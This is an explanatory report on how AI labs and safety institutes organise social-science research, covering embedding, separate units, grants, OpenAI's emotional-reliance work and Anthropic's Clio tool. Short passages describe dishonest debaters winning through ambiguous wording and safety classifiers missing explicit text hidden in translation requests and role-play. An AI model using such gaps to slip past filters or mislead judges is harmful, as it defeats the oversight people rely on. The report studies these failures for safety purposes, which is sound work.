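# How AI Labs and Government Safety Institutes Organise the Work of Psychologists, Cognitive Scientists and Social Scientists

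## Who these researchers are and how organisations can employ them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and government bodies that test and study advanced AI hire computer scientists and engineers first. Many also hire people from psychology, cognitive science, economics, sociology, anthropology, political science, philosophy, and science and technology studies (the study of how technologies and societies shape each other). This report calls these fields "non-computing disciplines" and the government bodies "safety institutes", whatever their current names. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (UK government, 2025) lists nine countries and the European Union as members of the institutes' international network.

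### What each discipline can contribute

A psychologist can study whether chatbots make people emotionally dependent on them. Usage logs alone cannot answer this, because people who are already lonely may seek out chatbots. The published evidence is mixed. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that measures how far chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, cites several studies that link AI companions with more loneliness on average, and with growing dependence in a subgroup of users. It also cites one in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being.

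Psychologists can separate cause from correlation with a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns participants to conditions by chance so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the condition. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an RCT in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Psychologists can also read people's conversations with AI to learn how they express dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users tended to express dependence after they had confided a problem and received comfort. One user felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else".

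Economists can study how AI affects jobs and whose jobs it affects. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, asks in its *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* how anyone will become a senior lawyer or programmer if AI takes over the tasks on which juniors learn their trade. Average effects hide differences between junior and senior workers. Field research in customer support, for example, found that AI raised productivity overall, but much more for novices than for experienced staff. Employers might respond by hiring more novices or fewer, and this can't be predicted from productivity figures alone.

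An anthropologist can study how people use a tool at work. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), on small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, starts from the observation that AI output is easy to reuse even when people are unsure whether it is correct or suitable. Someone has to check it, adapt it and take responsibility for it, often across several languages, and benchmark scores don't measure this work.

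The other disciplines have questions just as concrete:

- Cognitive science: if the people who rate AI answers take more time over each one, does the better judgement make up for the smaller number of ratings?
- Sociology: when much of a population consults the same few models, do its beliefs and writing styles converge?
- Political science: what would an emergency hotline for AI look like, and would it connect states, companies or both?
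- Philosophy: what should a system aim at when people's values conflict and change over time?
- Science and technology studies: what becomes of a sentencing algorithm built for accurate prediction when the judge who uses it cares more about second chances?

In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) write that engineers often look at one product and the physical harm it might do, and miss social or emotional harms that build up across many systems. They also write that social scientists' accounts of justice or inequality can be too complex, or their remedies too sweeping, to help an engineer who must choose a measure soon.

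### The 2019 argument for social scientists in AI safety

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who were then at OpenAI, is still cited in later research agendas for its argument. The paper concerns alignment, the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Human values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers can instead ask people many questions about which action or answer is better, train a model on the replies, and then optimise the AI system to score well according to that model.

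People do not answer such questions reliably, so machine learning is not the only source of uncertainty. People have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and some questions need more thought than anyone has time for. How a question is asked also matters. People may answer "do you prefer A or B?" less accurately than the same question asked in light of a particular argument. The quality of the training signal therefore depends on facts about human psychology, and finding those out requires experiments on people.

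Irving and Askell worked this through for one method, debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. Each system is trained only to win, so the method succeeds only if the most convincing argument is also true and useful. That might be the case with a capable judge, because the honest system can expose a lie and the judge can follow reasoning they would never have produced alone. But if the judge enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed, training would reward the system that confirms it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate corrects human error when judges are above some threshold of ability and amplifies it when they are below, but they did not know which side people fall on.

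The AI systems of 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so the paper proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Irving and Askell had already tried this informally. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and one of them lied about it, while the judge saw only a pixel or two. The honest player usually won. They distrusted the result because a judge could catch a human liar by demanding many details quickly, which might not work on a machine. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. They let the judge ask questions in the next attempt.

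These small trials mainly showed that good experiments of this kind need training that machine-learning researchers lack. That gap explains the call for experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists to study whether judging skill carries over from one subject to another, whether practice improves it, and whether groups judge better than individuals. A companion announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* by Irving and Askell, advertised full-time posts at OpenAI for social science researchers to run the experiments.

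Later work bore out the worry about judges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps a list of research problems for a grant programme, and AISI's *Cognitive Science* page credits the 2019 paper as inspiration for several of them. It also cites OpenAI experiments in which dishonest human debaters won through ambiguous wording, or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. One part of the original case has aged: models now argue fluently in plain language, so there is less need for people to stand in for them. The judge is still human. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper on which Irving is a co-author, point out that human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system. They name five places where it gives way:

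- biased and context-dependent judgement
- values that differ between people
- limited attention
- weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to check the work.

Cognitive science has so far had a limited role in shaping the most advanced AI systems, according to *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, who want the field to have a larger one.

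The 2019 argument is also narrower than its title. It supports hiring people who can run controlled experiments on judgement, but it includes no obvious job for an anthropologist or a sociologist. The machine-learning researchers who designed the method would still choose the problem.

### Three arrangements, four features

An organisation can get these skills in three ways. It can embed researchers in a technical or product team, where they usually report to the team's manager. It can set up a separate unit with its own head, agenda and budget. Or it can make an outside arrangement, such as a grant, data-access agreement, residency or advisory council, with people whose main employer is elsewhere. The table compares how the three usually work on four features, though a contract can change any of them.

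| | Who sets the question | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded researcher | The team's manager, with some room for the researcher's own proposals | The employer, from the team's budget | The researcher sees most of what the team sees | The employer |
| Separate unit | The unit's head, within limits that the leadership sets | The employer, from the unit's budget | Staff see internal data, but may have to ask the teams that hold it | The employer, on the advice of the unit's head |
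| Outside arrangement | The funder's call for proposals, the researcher, or a bargain between them | The funder, often alongside a university | The researcher sees only what the agreement releases | The researcher, within the terms of the agreement |

The last column depends on publication review, which is the employer's or funder's right to check, delay, change or stop a publication. Outside researchers can also be subject to it, since a data-access agreement may contain a review clause as strict as any in an employment contract.

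Real cases can fit more than one row of the table. The Anthropic Institute, whose agenda covers the work of the company's societal-impacts team and others, looks like a separate unit because it studies the effects of AI with information from inside the company and commits to publishing what it learns. But Anthropic developed the agenda with staff from across the company and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is charged with holding the company to the long-term benefit of humanity. The institute also funds four-month fellowships for people outside the company to work on its questions.

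AISI funds outside researchers through its grant programme, the Alignment Project, and has a good deal of influence over the questions they study. In the first round, it chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields that included economics and cognitive science. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI offers its own staff to help shape the projects. A cognitive scientist with a grant may work on a problem that AISI wrote without being an AISI employee.

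Working from outside an organisation also has advantages. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) compares collaboration inside a company with participation by outsiders such as users and affected communities. The insiders in that study were members of a software development team, not social scientists, but the same division of labour applies. Insiders can work a rule into daily practice so that it does not become box-ticking, while outsiders can identify harms that developers do not see and give those affected a voice. An organisation that uses only one arrangement should expect to lose some of these benefits.

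### Service, synthesis and disagreement

Where people sit does not determine how they work together. The social scientists Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys studied climate research, ethnography in the IT industry and collaborations between artists and scientists. In a 2008 article, they distinguished three modes of interdisciplinary work (reprinted in part in Vienni-Baptista, Fletcher and Lyall, *Foundations of Interdisciplinary and Transdisciplinary Research*, 2023). To see how the modes differ, suppose a company notices that some users talk to its chatbot for hours every night, and a psychologist joins the project.

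In the subordination-service mode, one discipline fills a gap in another and has no say in which questions it answers. For example, a product team might ask a psychologist for a questionnaire on user satisfaction. The psychologist writes a good one, but nobody discusses whether satisfaction is the right thing to measure.

In the integrative-synthesis mode, the disciplines combine on roughly equal terms. The psychologist and the engineers use a clinical scale and patterns in the usage data to build a measure of dependence that neither side could have made alone. They then train the chatbot to avoid replies that raise the score.

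Work in the agonistic-antagonistic mode starts by disputing a discipline's assumptions. For example, a product team may count return visits as proof that users value the product. A psychologist objects that for some users the visits are a symptom of a problem, so the team's definition of success is wrong. If the company accepts the objection, it has to drop its main metric and rethink what the product is for.

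Barry, Born and Weszkalnys thought that the service mode tends to keep disciplines stable and inhibit change in what they know. Synthesis may bring such change but does not guarantee it, while practitioners of the quarrelsome mode set out to produce it. Barry, Born and Weszkalnys also warned against reading the modes too rigidly, because several can coexist in one field, and in the IT industry engineers sometimes end up serving ethnographers. A service role can still be useful. The psychologist's questionnaire might reveal distress that nobody expected, and the team might act on it. But a psychologist in this role does not get to change a badly chosen question.

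### What would count as success or failure

An arrangement works if an observer can check that the researchers' contribution was preserved. "Contribution preserved" means that their work changed what the organisation knows or does, without losing its meaning along the way. An observer should be able to trace a later change to a dated finding, such as a different test, a new training method, a postponed launch or a withdrawn public claim. The researchers should also recognise their finding in the result. If the psychologist in the invented case warned about dependence and the company responded by adding a satisfaction survey, the contribution was lost even though something changed. Published knowledge also counts, provided that unwelcome results are published along with welcome ones.

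A team is marginalised when it exists but lacks the data, standing or routes to decisions that it needs to have an effect. Schiff and colleagues had a version of this in mind when they described social scientists in an external advisory role "without real say". The signs are fairly mundane:

- requests for data go unanswered, or the data arrives too late to use;
- the team has no part in release review, the formal step at which an organisation decides whether a model or product may be launched;
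- its reports reach decision-makers after the decision;
- nobody has to reply to its recommendations.

The label is justified if several of these signs appear over a whole cycle of development and release with no traceable change to offset them, since a single sign in a bad month proves little.

Reputation management means using a team mainly to improve the organisation's image. It is harder to establish because it depends on motive. Critics call it ethics washing when the team works on ethics. Schiff and colleagues argue that company motives are usually a mixture of real concern, commercial logic and signalling, held by different people in the same company. Conduct is easier to check than motive. The label fits when an organisation publicly cites a team as evidence of its responsibility while the team shows signs of marginalisation internally, or when publication review lets through only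 flattering results. Good publicity alone is not evidence of reputation management, since a team can improve both a company's image and its products.

Outsiders will often lack the records to tell whether research changed a decision, and can then only say that they don't know. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that its institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". That is a forecast, and showing that it came true would require a specific finding, a date and a decision that changed because of the finding.

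## Placing social scientists inside technical teams

An embedded researcher can share findings with the technical team more directly than researchers in a separate unit or outside the organisation can, but also depends more on the team's goodwill.

### From hiring to release

Embedding usually starts when the manager of a technical team asks for a new post. The manager writes the job description, interviews candidates with a few engineers and pays the salary from the team's budget. The same manager assigns the work, judges it and has a large say in promotion. Job titles often don't show a person's field. For example, Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes Amanda Askell, a philosopher, as a member of Anthropic's technical staff.

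Suppose a psychologist joins a post-training team, which shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Early in development, the team chooses which behaviours to work on, and the psychologist can argue for including emotional dependence. If the team agrees, the psychologist can write or check the definition, sample conversations, good and bad replies, and scoring instructions it needs. Before launch, the psychologist runs tests and reports the results to the release review. After launch, usage data may show that the definition missed something, in which case the work starts again.

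OpenAI has published an account of how it did this for dependence, which it calls emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sets out five steps:

1. Staff define the problem by mapping the types of harm.
2. They begin to measure it, using tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions and policies.
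4. Staff retrain the model and change the product.
5. They measure again and repeat the work where needed.

OpenAI uses written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to turn the concept into something engineers can use. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and describes good and bad replies. In one published example, a user would rather talk to AI than to people. The desired reply is warm but explains that the model is there to add to what people give and cannot replace them. Clinicians wrote some of the ideal replies in this programme and rated the model's attempts.

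Dependence is hard to measure because it is rare in the data. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports a billion weekly users, so that share would be 1.5 million people. Because such cases are a small fraction of the total, a detector that catches most of them also flags many harmless conversations.

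Automated graders found that 97% of the new model's replies complied with the guide in more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians counted 42% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. These figures measure the model's replies and don't show whether users became less dependent. Finding that out would require a study of the users.

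The clinicians also disagreed with one another. Across the mental-health categories, they reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. Two people choosing between "desirable" and "undesirable" by coin toss would agree half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. An engineer who asks one psychologist what a good reply looks like might get a different answer from another.

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. This is a lasting, dated change, but it is weaker evidence for embedding than it looks, because the more than 170 clinicians who took part came from an outside network and, in the five-step process, experts review definitions that staff have already drafted. Andrea Vallone, a safety researcher, led the work inside OpenAI and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, has since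 moved to Anthropic. OpenAI did hire one clinician, a full-time psychiatrist, to help research the effects of its products on users, according to a company statement quoted by Futurism. Gizmodo dates the appointment to March 2025. The public record does not connect the psychiatrist to any particular change in the model.

Clinicians had more control over the definitions in MentalHealthBench, a test OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two specialists independently wrote scoring criteria for each of 1,215 invented conversations, and a third reviewed them. Each behaviour was worth between minus 10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. OpenAI still designed the test, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the results.

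An outside test supports part of the claimed improvement. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from several companies. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes still responded poorly in less obvious cases, such as role-play about suicide.

### The case for embedding

Much of the argument for embedding comes from Erik Fisher, a researcher at Arizona State University who spent 33 months studying an engineering laboratory from the inside. Governments try to steer science when they fund it and again when they regulate its products. In between, researchers make many small choices that nobody outside the laboratory sees. *Socio-technical Integration Research*, a chapter by Fisher and Daan Schuurbiers, calls this period the "midstream". A social scientist who is present then can raise a question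 while the answer is still easy to act on. In an AI company, changing the definition of a good reply before training may take a meeting. After launch, the same change may take another round of training and a public explanation.

Working inside a technical team also gives social scientists access to its data. OpenAI could estimate how many users were becoming attached to ChatGPT because it holds the conversations. A university psychologist with the same question would have to recruit volunteers or negotiate for access.

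Advocates also value daily contact because technical staff listen more readily to someone who understands their work. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes a political scientist, Shannon Conley, who joined a genetics laboratory knowing almost nothing about its methods. She learned to run its DNA-copying experiments well enough to impress the geneticists, which earned their trust and let her ask harder questions about the social side of their research.

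Askell also argues that a model may end up with different values in medicine and politics if many specialists each add instructions for their own area. Someone who sees how the model behaves across all areas can keep it consistent. This is a good reason to give an insider authority, though it also concentrates a lot of judgement in a few people.

### Askell, Hitzig and the philosophers at Google DeepMind

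Askell, who co-wrote the 2019 argument for social scientists in AI safety, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2021, according to Observer. She now heads the team that shapes Claude's character. She and another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, led the writing of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document of more than 20,000 words on how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

The document is part of the training process, so a philosopher's paragraph about honesty can affect what the next model learns. Askell explained the process in an interview for Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell's *Scaling Laws* (2026). Some training teaches the model what the document contains. In supervised learning, where a model learns from examples, the model generates conversations to which the document might apply, reads the whole document and works out what it implies for each case. Anthropic can use the results as training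 examples. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the model compares several replies and judges which fits the document best, and that judgement becomes the reward.

Askell's reasons for preferring judgement to rules show what a philosopher can add to such a team. An engineer might well write a rule that the model must always give a distressed person the same list of resources, and check only that the model obeys it. The list may be useless in that person's country. Askell worries more that a model trained on the rule might generalise and become the sort of agent that follows simple rules even when they do not help the person.

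This case does well on the test of whether a contribution was preserved. The text is public and dated, its lead authors are known, and Anthropic trains on it. Askell also regards it as binding on herself. If she wanted to train a model towards something different, she would expect Anthropic to change the text and publish the new version. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from statements by Anthropic's own staff, and it does not show how closely the model's behaviour follows the text.

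Askell's position is also unusual for an embedded researcher because she runs the team. Many hard decisions come to her. She consults other teams and their experts, and goes to more senior people when she is unsure or a decision seems above her level. A company that puts a junior philosopher under an engineering manager should not expect the same influence.

One philosopher cannot stand in for the other disciplines either. Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested to Askell that the document reflects the values of rich Western democracies and has little on social harmony. Askell answered that the aim is a character like that of a well-liked traveller, whom people in many cultures would think good even where they disagree. Operators, the businesses that build on Claude, can also adjust its emphasis for a particular country. But whether people in Lagos or Osaka would like such a character is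 an empirical question that an anthropologist or a cross-cultural psychologist would know how to study.

In 2026 Anthropic announced that the economist Zoë Hitzig was joining from OpenAI "to connect our economics work to model training and development". She belongs to the Anthropic Institute, a separate unit, so her job is to link two parts of the company. Unlike a lone embedded researcher, an economist in such a post has colleagues in the same field. Her say over training depends on whether the training teams have to work with her, which Anthropic has not made public.

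Anthropic's economists have found a question that they would need to work with technical teams to answer. In September 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, said his team wanted to test whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. He did not know whether this was possible, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

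At the same event, the economist Jason Furman asked whether a model that replaced his research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory said both, since Furman would gain and the assistant would lose. A training target needs a label for each case, and here the right label depends on whose job the grader has in mind. The economists would have to decide whose job counts before an engineer could train a model on the distinction.

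Google DeepMind's reported appointments are also in philosophy. Observer reports that Iason Gabriel, who has a background in political philosophy, leads the company's work on AI and morality, and that the company hired Henry Shevlin to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for more general AI. These research topics don't show whether either philosopher can change how a model is trained, so the two appointments are not yet evidence that embedding works.

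### What happened when laboratories took in social scientists

Embedding has a longer and better-studied history in other sciences. Fisher's Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR) placed social scientists and humanities scholars in laboratories working on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. The US National Science Foundation funded the project, which coordinated 30 studies in 13 countries, each meant to last 12 weeks. Ten doctoral students formed the core group, and each studied two comparable laboratories in different places. Fisher's report on the results is on Grantome, a database of research grants.

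The visitors looked for decisions that laboratory members were about to make, rather than bringing a list of ethical problems. For each decision, they worked through a set of questions with the laboratory members, which Fisher calls the decision protocol. The questions covered the goal, the problem that had come up, what the researchers could do differently, and whom the work might affect. The laboratory members then decided for themselves whether to change anything.

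Many of the laboratory members at first denied making decisions. Fisher and Guston report that a laboratory director told Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." At the end of one exercise, a member of the same laboratory said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Engineers in an AI company may see their choices similarly. Choosing which of two replies a grader should prefer can feel like a technical detail, but it also decides what the company considers good for the user.

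In 93% of the studies, participants came to see their work differently. Two-thirds recorded practical changes to procedures or research directions. All 11 studies that used the protocol frequently recorded such changes, as did about 9 of the 11 that used it infrequently, a figure inferred from Fisher's percentages. The 8 that did not structure the collaboration around the protocol recorded none, so simply having a social scientist in the room seems to have led to little practical change.

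These figures probably overstate the protocol's effect. The social scientists chose whether to use it, may have used it more in laboratories that were already friendly, and documented the changes themselves. Any laboratory would also welcome some of the changes, such as one that cut a treatment process by nearly 15 hours and another that produced a new approach to a failed experiment. STIR shows that structured questions can help technical staff notice options they had overlooked, but it is much weaker evidence that a team will give up something it wants.

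A psychologist at a company could easily use the same method, asking the same questions before each training run, but would work under different conditions. STIR's students did not depend on the laboratories for a salary or a promotion, and they left after a few months. An employee depends on the company for both, and has to keep working with the same people after questioning a launch.

Ana Viseu, a scholar of science and technology studies, had a role closer to a company job. She spent three years as the in-house social scientist at the Cornell NanoScale Facility, a shared nanotechnology laboratory in the United States. Her 2015 article *Caring for nanotechnology?* warns about this kind of role. In her account, integration became a kind of care work that fell to the social scientist, who was supposed to observe without disturbing anything. The work was an intellectual and emotional burden,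 and much of it was invisible to others.

Her account is only one person's, from a field in which US policy called for including social scientists. A manager at an AI company who asks for a psychologist presumably wants one, which should help. But the newcomer could easily face a stronger expectation not to disturb the work where delays cost money.

In their 2015 article *Taking roles in interdisciplinary collaborations*, Andrew Balmer and colleagues describe the roles they found themselves playing as social scientists working with synthetic biologists in the United Kingdom. These include speaking for the public, predicting the consequences of research and criticising it. Such roles can be useful, but they leave the science itself to the scientists. The roles carry over to companies more readily than the funding arrangements behind them. For example, a psychologist seen as "the well-being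 person" may get every question about vulnerable users but none about what the product should reward.

### How embedding fails

OpenAI's first research on emotional attachment shows how little researchers can achieve with access but no authority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the company's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The researchers had expected the humanlike voice mode to matter, but it made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

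The researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. They were not sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The researchers had inside access, a university partner and a published finding, but no way to make the product team give them an answer.

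The criticism of the study may have been fair, since a link between heavy use and poor outcomes does not show which causes which. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so the company could have tested it on some users while the argument continued.

A researcher can also gradually end up in a service role without anyone intending it. The early sign is that every request is for a task the team has already defined, such as "please check this questionnaire". A manager can check by counting how many of the researcher's own questions the team took up over the past few months. If it took up none, the researcher is providing a service, however much the team values it.

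Isolation is easier to spot. An isolated researcher hears about decisions after the team has made them, or has no colleague who can judge the research methods. Lacking such a colleague matters more than it may seem, because engineers who doubt a study on people may have nobody but the researcher to ask whether their doubts are sound.

The hardest failure to notice is when the researcher adopts the team's aims. Someone who wants to be useful learns the team's language and starts to present every concern as a change in a score. This can be good communication, but it becomes a problem when the researcher stops asking whether the score measures the right thing. For example, a psychologist who once asked whether people were becoming dependent may end up reporting only that 97% of replies complied with the guide. Such a researcher may still be popular and productive, so a manager's satisfaction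 is poor evidence that the arrangement works.

STIR's own approach carries some of this risk. Its investigators were not supposed to think of themselves as ethically enlightened, and the hosts were free to ignore them. This made the hosts less defensive, but the approach is better suited to questions about how to do the work than to doubts about whether to do it.

### Remedies

Dual reporting gives the researcher two managers. The head of the technical team directs the daily work. A senior person from the researcher's own field, elsewhere in the organisation, reviews the methods, has a say in pay and promotion, and can take disagreements higher up. STIR's doctoral students had something like this, as Fisher met and mentored them regularly and they had dissertation advisers outside the laboratories. The arrangement might be one reason they could keep asking unwelcome questions, although the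 project did not test its effect separately.

Two managers can also make conflicting demands, with no clear way to resolve them. The contract should state who decides on priorities and who decides whether a study is sound. If the technical manager alone controls promotion, the second reporting line will offer little protection.

Embedding social scientists in pairs deals more directly with isolation. They can check each other's work, and an objection from both is harder to dismiss as one person's temperament. The disagreement among OpenAI's clinicians is a good argument for pairing, because a team with only one specialist wouldn't see that specialists disagree. However, a small team may not be able to afford a second salary. A cheaper version pairs the social scientist with an engineer who shares responsibility for the result. This helps with implementation, but the engineer can't review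 the psychology. STIR didn't test either version, because it paired laboratories rather than people.

In 2016, Balmer and colleagues published *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*. (ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social issues that funders used to hand to social scientists as a separate task.) One rule is to talk openly about goals that the partners do not share. A product team and a psychologist could do this before the post begins by writing down what each would count as success and what evidence would persuade them to delay a launch.

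Teams also need a procedure for settling disagreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, covers oversight and dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication for outside groups that OpenAI brings on site to test its models' alignment and safeguards. A psychologist employed by the lab has less protection than these assessors, who have their own employers, so an agreed procedure matters more. It could be as simple as a rule that the product team must accept a recommendation, test it or reject it with reasons by a set date. With such a rule, OpenAI's researchers would not have had to guess how hard to push for a break reminder.

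## Running a separate societal-impacts unit inside a company

Researchers in a separate unit don't need an engineering manager's approval for each research question, and they have colleagues who can judge their methods. They also work farther from the people who train models and design products. Anthropic's societal-impacts team, which studies how AI affects people individually and collectively, shows both these advantages and this distance.

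Much of the public information about the team comes from *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile in The Verge. Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the office visit, so the members' praise of their executives deserves somewhat less weight than usual, and their complaints probably deserve more.

### From one person to nine

Deep Ganguli started the team alone, when Anthropic was a research lab without a product. According to Stanford HAI's *Deep Ganguli*, he has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and previously directed research programmes at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had alarmed him. His friend Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, recruited him to make sure AI "interacts positively with people".

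Esin Durmus joined in February 2023, a month before Claude launched. Alex Tamkin was the third member. By December 2025 the team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000.

The team's members came from different fields. Durmus had long been interested in computer science, linguistics and how people influence each other's opinions online. Kunal Handa was a graduate student studying how babies learn concepts when he wrote to Tamkin unprompted. Saffron Huang had co-founded a non-profit that sought public input into decisions about AI. Miles McCain, a research engineer, built the team's main tool.

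Handa and Huang were choosing between Anthropic and graduate school at MIT. Ganguli told them that they could do the same research at Anthropic with help from engineers, designers and product managers. Their main worry was whether they would be freer to publish unwelcome results at a university. Ganguli answered that, in his experience so far, the team could publish such results, although its work still needs Anthropic's approval.

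Executives rarely assign projects, and the team often gets the idea for a study from the data of the previous one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once messaged Ganguli to propose research on the economic effects of AI, not realising that the team was already discussing it. That research became the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude in different US states and countries. Amodei's message suggests that he knew little about the team's plans. Ganguli, who had the most contact with executives, did not talk to Amodei regularly but met Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, every month.

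One early project did influence the model's rules. In 2023 Huang's non-profit and Anthropic asked about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans to deliberate on how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic compared the results with its internal constitution and, according to Field, changed some rules. An outsider would need to know which ones to judge how much of the public's view Anthropic adopted.

### How Clio works

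Before Claude had users, the team could only test models and guess how people would use them. Soon millions of people were using Claude, but the team still could not see what they were using it for. Reading their conversations would have invaded their privacy, and there were far too many to read.

The team's answer was Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into a map of topics. Suppose an analyst wants to know what personal advice people seek:

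1. The analyst writes a question, such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" Claude answers it for each conversation in a sample and leaves out private details.
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each answer to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
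3. Claude looks at examples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. The analyst explores the result on screen and can colour the groups by, for example, how often Claude refused a request.

Researchers see only groups of conversations. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Information counts as private if it could identify a person or a small community, such as a village of 100 people. Because it is hard to guarantee privacy mathematically for free-text summaries, the team relied on several imperfect safeguards and tested them together. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, the team found no group with private data in the final output.

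To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It may be less accurate on real conversations, which are messier. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a team of nine could afford to run many studies.

If the question is worded vaguely, Claude may sort conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and researchers can't catch the error by reading the originals. Social scientists would recognise the problem from survey design, though there researchers can at least ask respondents what they meant. Anthropic said in 2026 that its own staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. It has also let outside research groups run studies with the tool.

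Clio is also poor at finding rare behaviour. A single case of extreme misuse does not form a group, so something dangerous may have happened even if Clio finds nothing.

### The misuse that Anthropic's filters missed

In late September 2024, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless and broke no rule, but together they pointed to a network of automated accounts producing spam. Authorised staff in Trust and Safety, the team that enforces Anthropic's usage rules, investigated the accounts and removed them.

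Anthropic uses a less private version of the tool for this kind of safety work. It turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. This is hard to avoid if the company wants to ban anyone, but the privacy results from the research version do not apply to the version used for enforcement.

The team also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The researchers then compared the average rating in each group with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so they broadly matched. The groups where they differed were more useful:

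- The classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked Claude to translate it.
- They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.
- They wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, and players of Dungeons & Dragons who were discussing combat statistics.

The researchers checked that Claude's ratings were reliable, then treated them as the correct answers. The exercise therefore compared two automated judges, and their disagreements showed staff where to look.

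Anthropic published all this in December 2024. McCain told Field that he was "pretty surprised" at how open the team could be about the weaknesses. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) said the tool was still being introduced across the company's enforcement systems. According to Field, the research led Anthropic to step up its detection of coordinated misuse, and McCain said that Clio became an important part of safety monitoring. By August 2026, Anthropic's standard practice was to pass aggregated data on violations found with the tool to the Safeguards team.

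This is good evidence of a preserved contribution. The finding is dated and public, monitoring changed afterwards, and one of the researchers recognises his work in that change. The spam accounts had already been removed before publication, so publication did not cause their removal. It is unclear whether the classifiers now catch explicit translations.

But this finding was easy for Anthropic to accept, because the company loses nothing by banning spammers who use the free version of Claude. A stronger test would be a finding that cost it money, for example that a popular feature makes some users dependent.

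### What the members said they lacked

Most members told Field they had more ideas than time. Tamkin said coordination had become harder as the company grew, and described talking to a dozen people and fixing 20 errors to get one report out. He has since moved to the alignment team. The unit has lost an experienced researcher, but a technical team now includes someone who knows the unit's work.

Most of the team also wanted Anthropic to use their research more in its models and in products such as the Claude chatbot and the programming tool Claude Code. Ganguli and Kaplan often discussed how to do this in their monthly meetings. This is the most revealing complaint in the profile. The team had excellent data and said that executives had always supported it, yet after four years it was still looking for a reliable way to get its research into the products.

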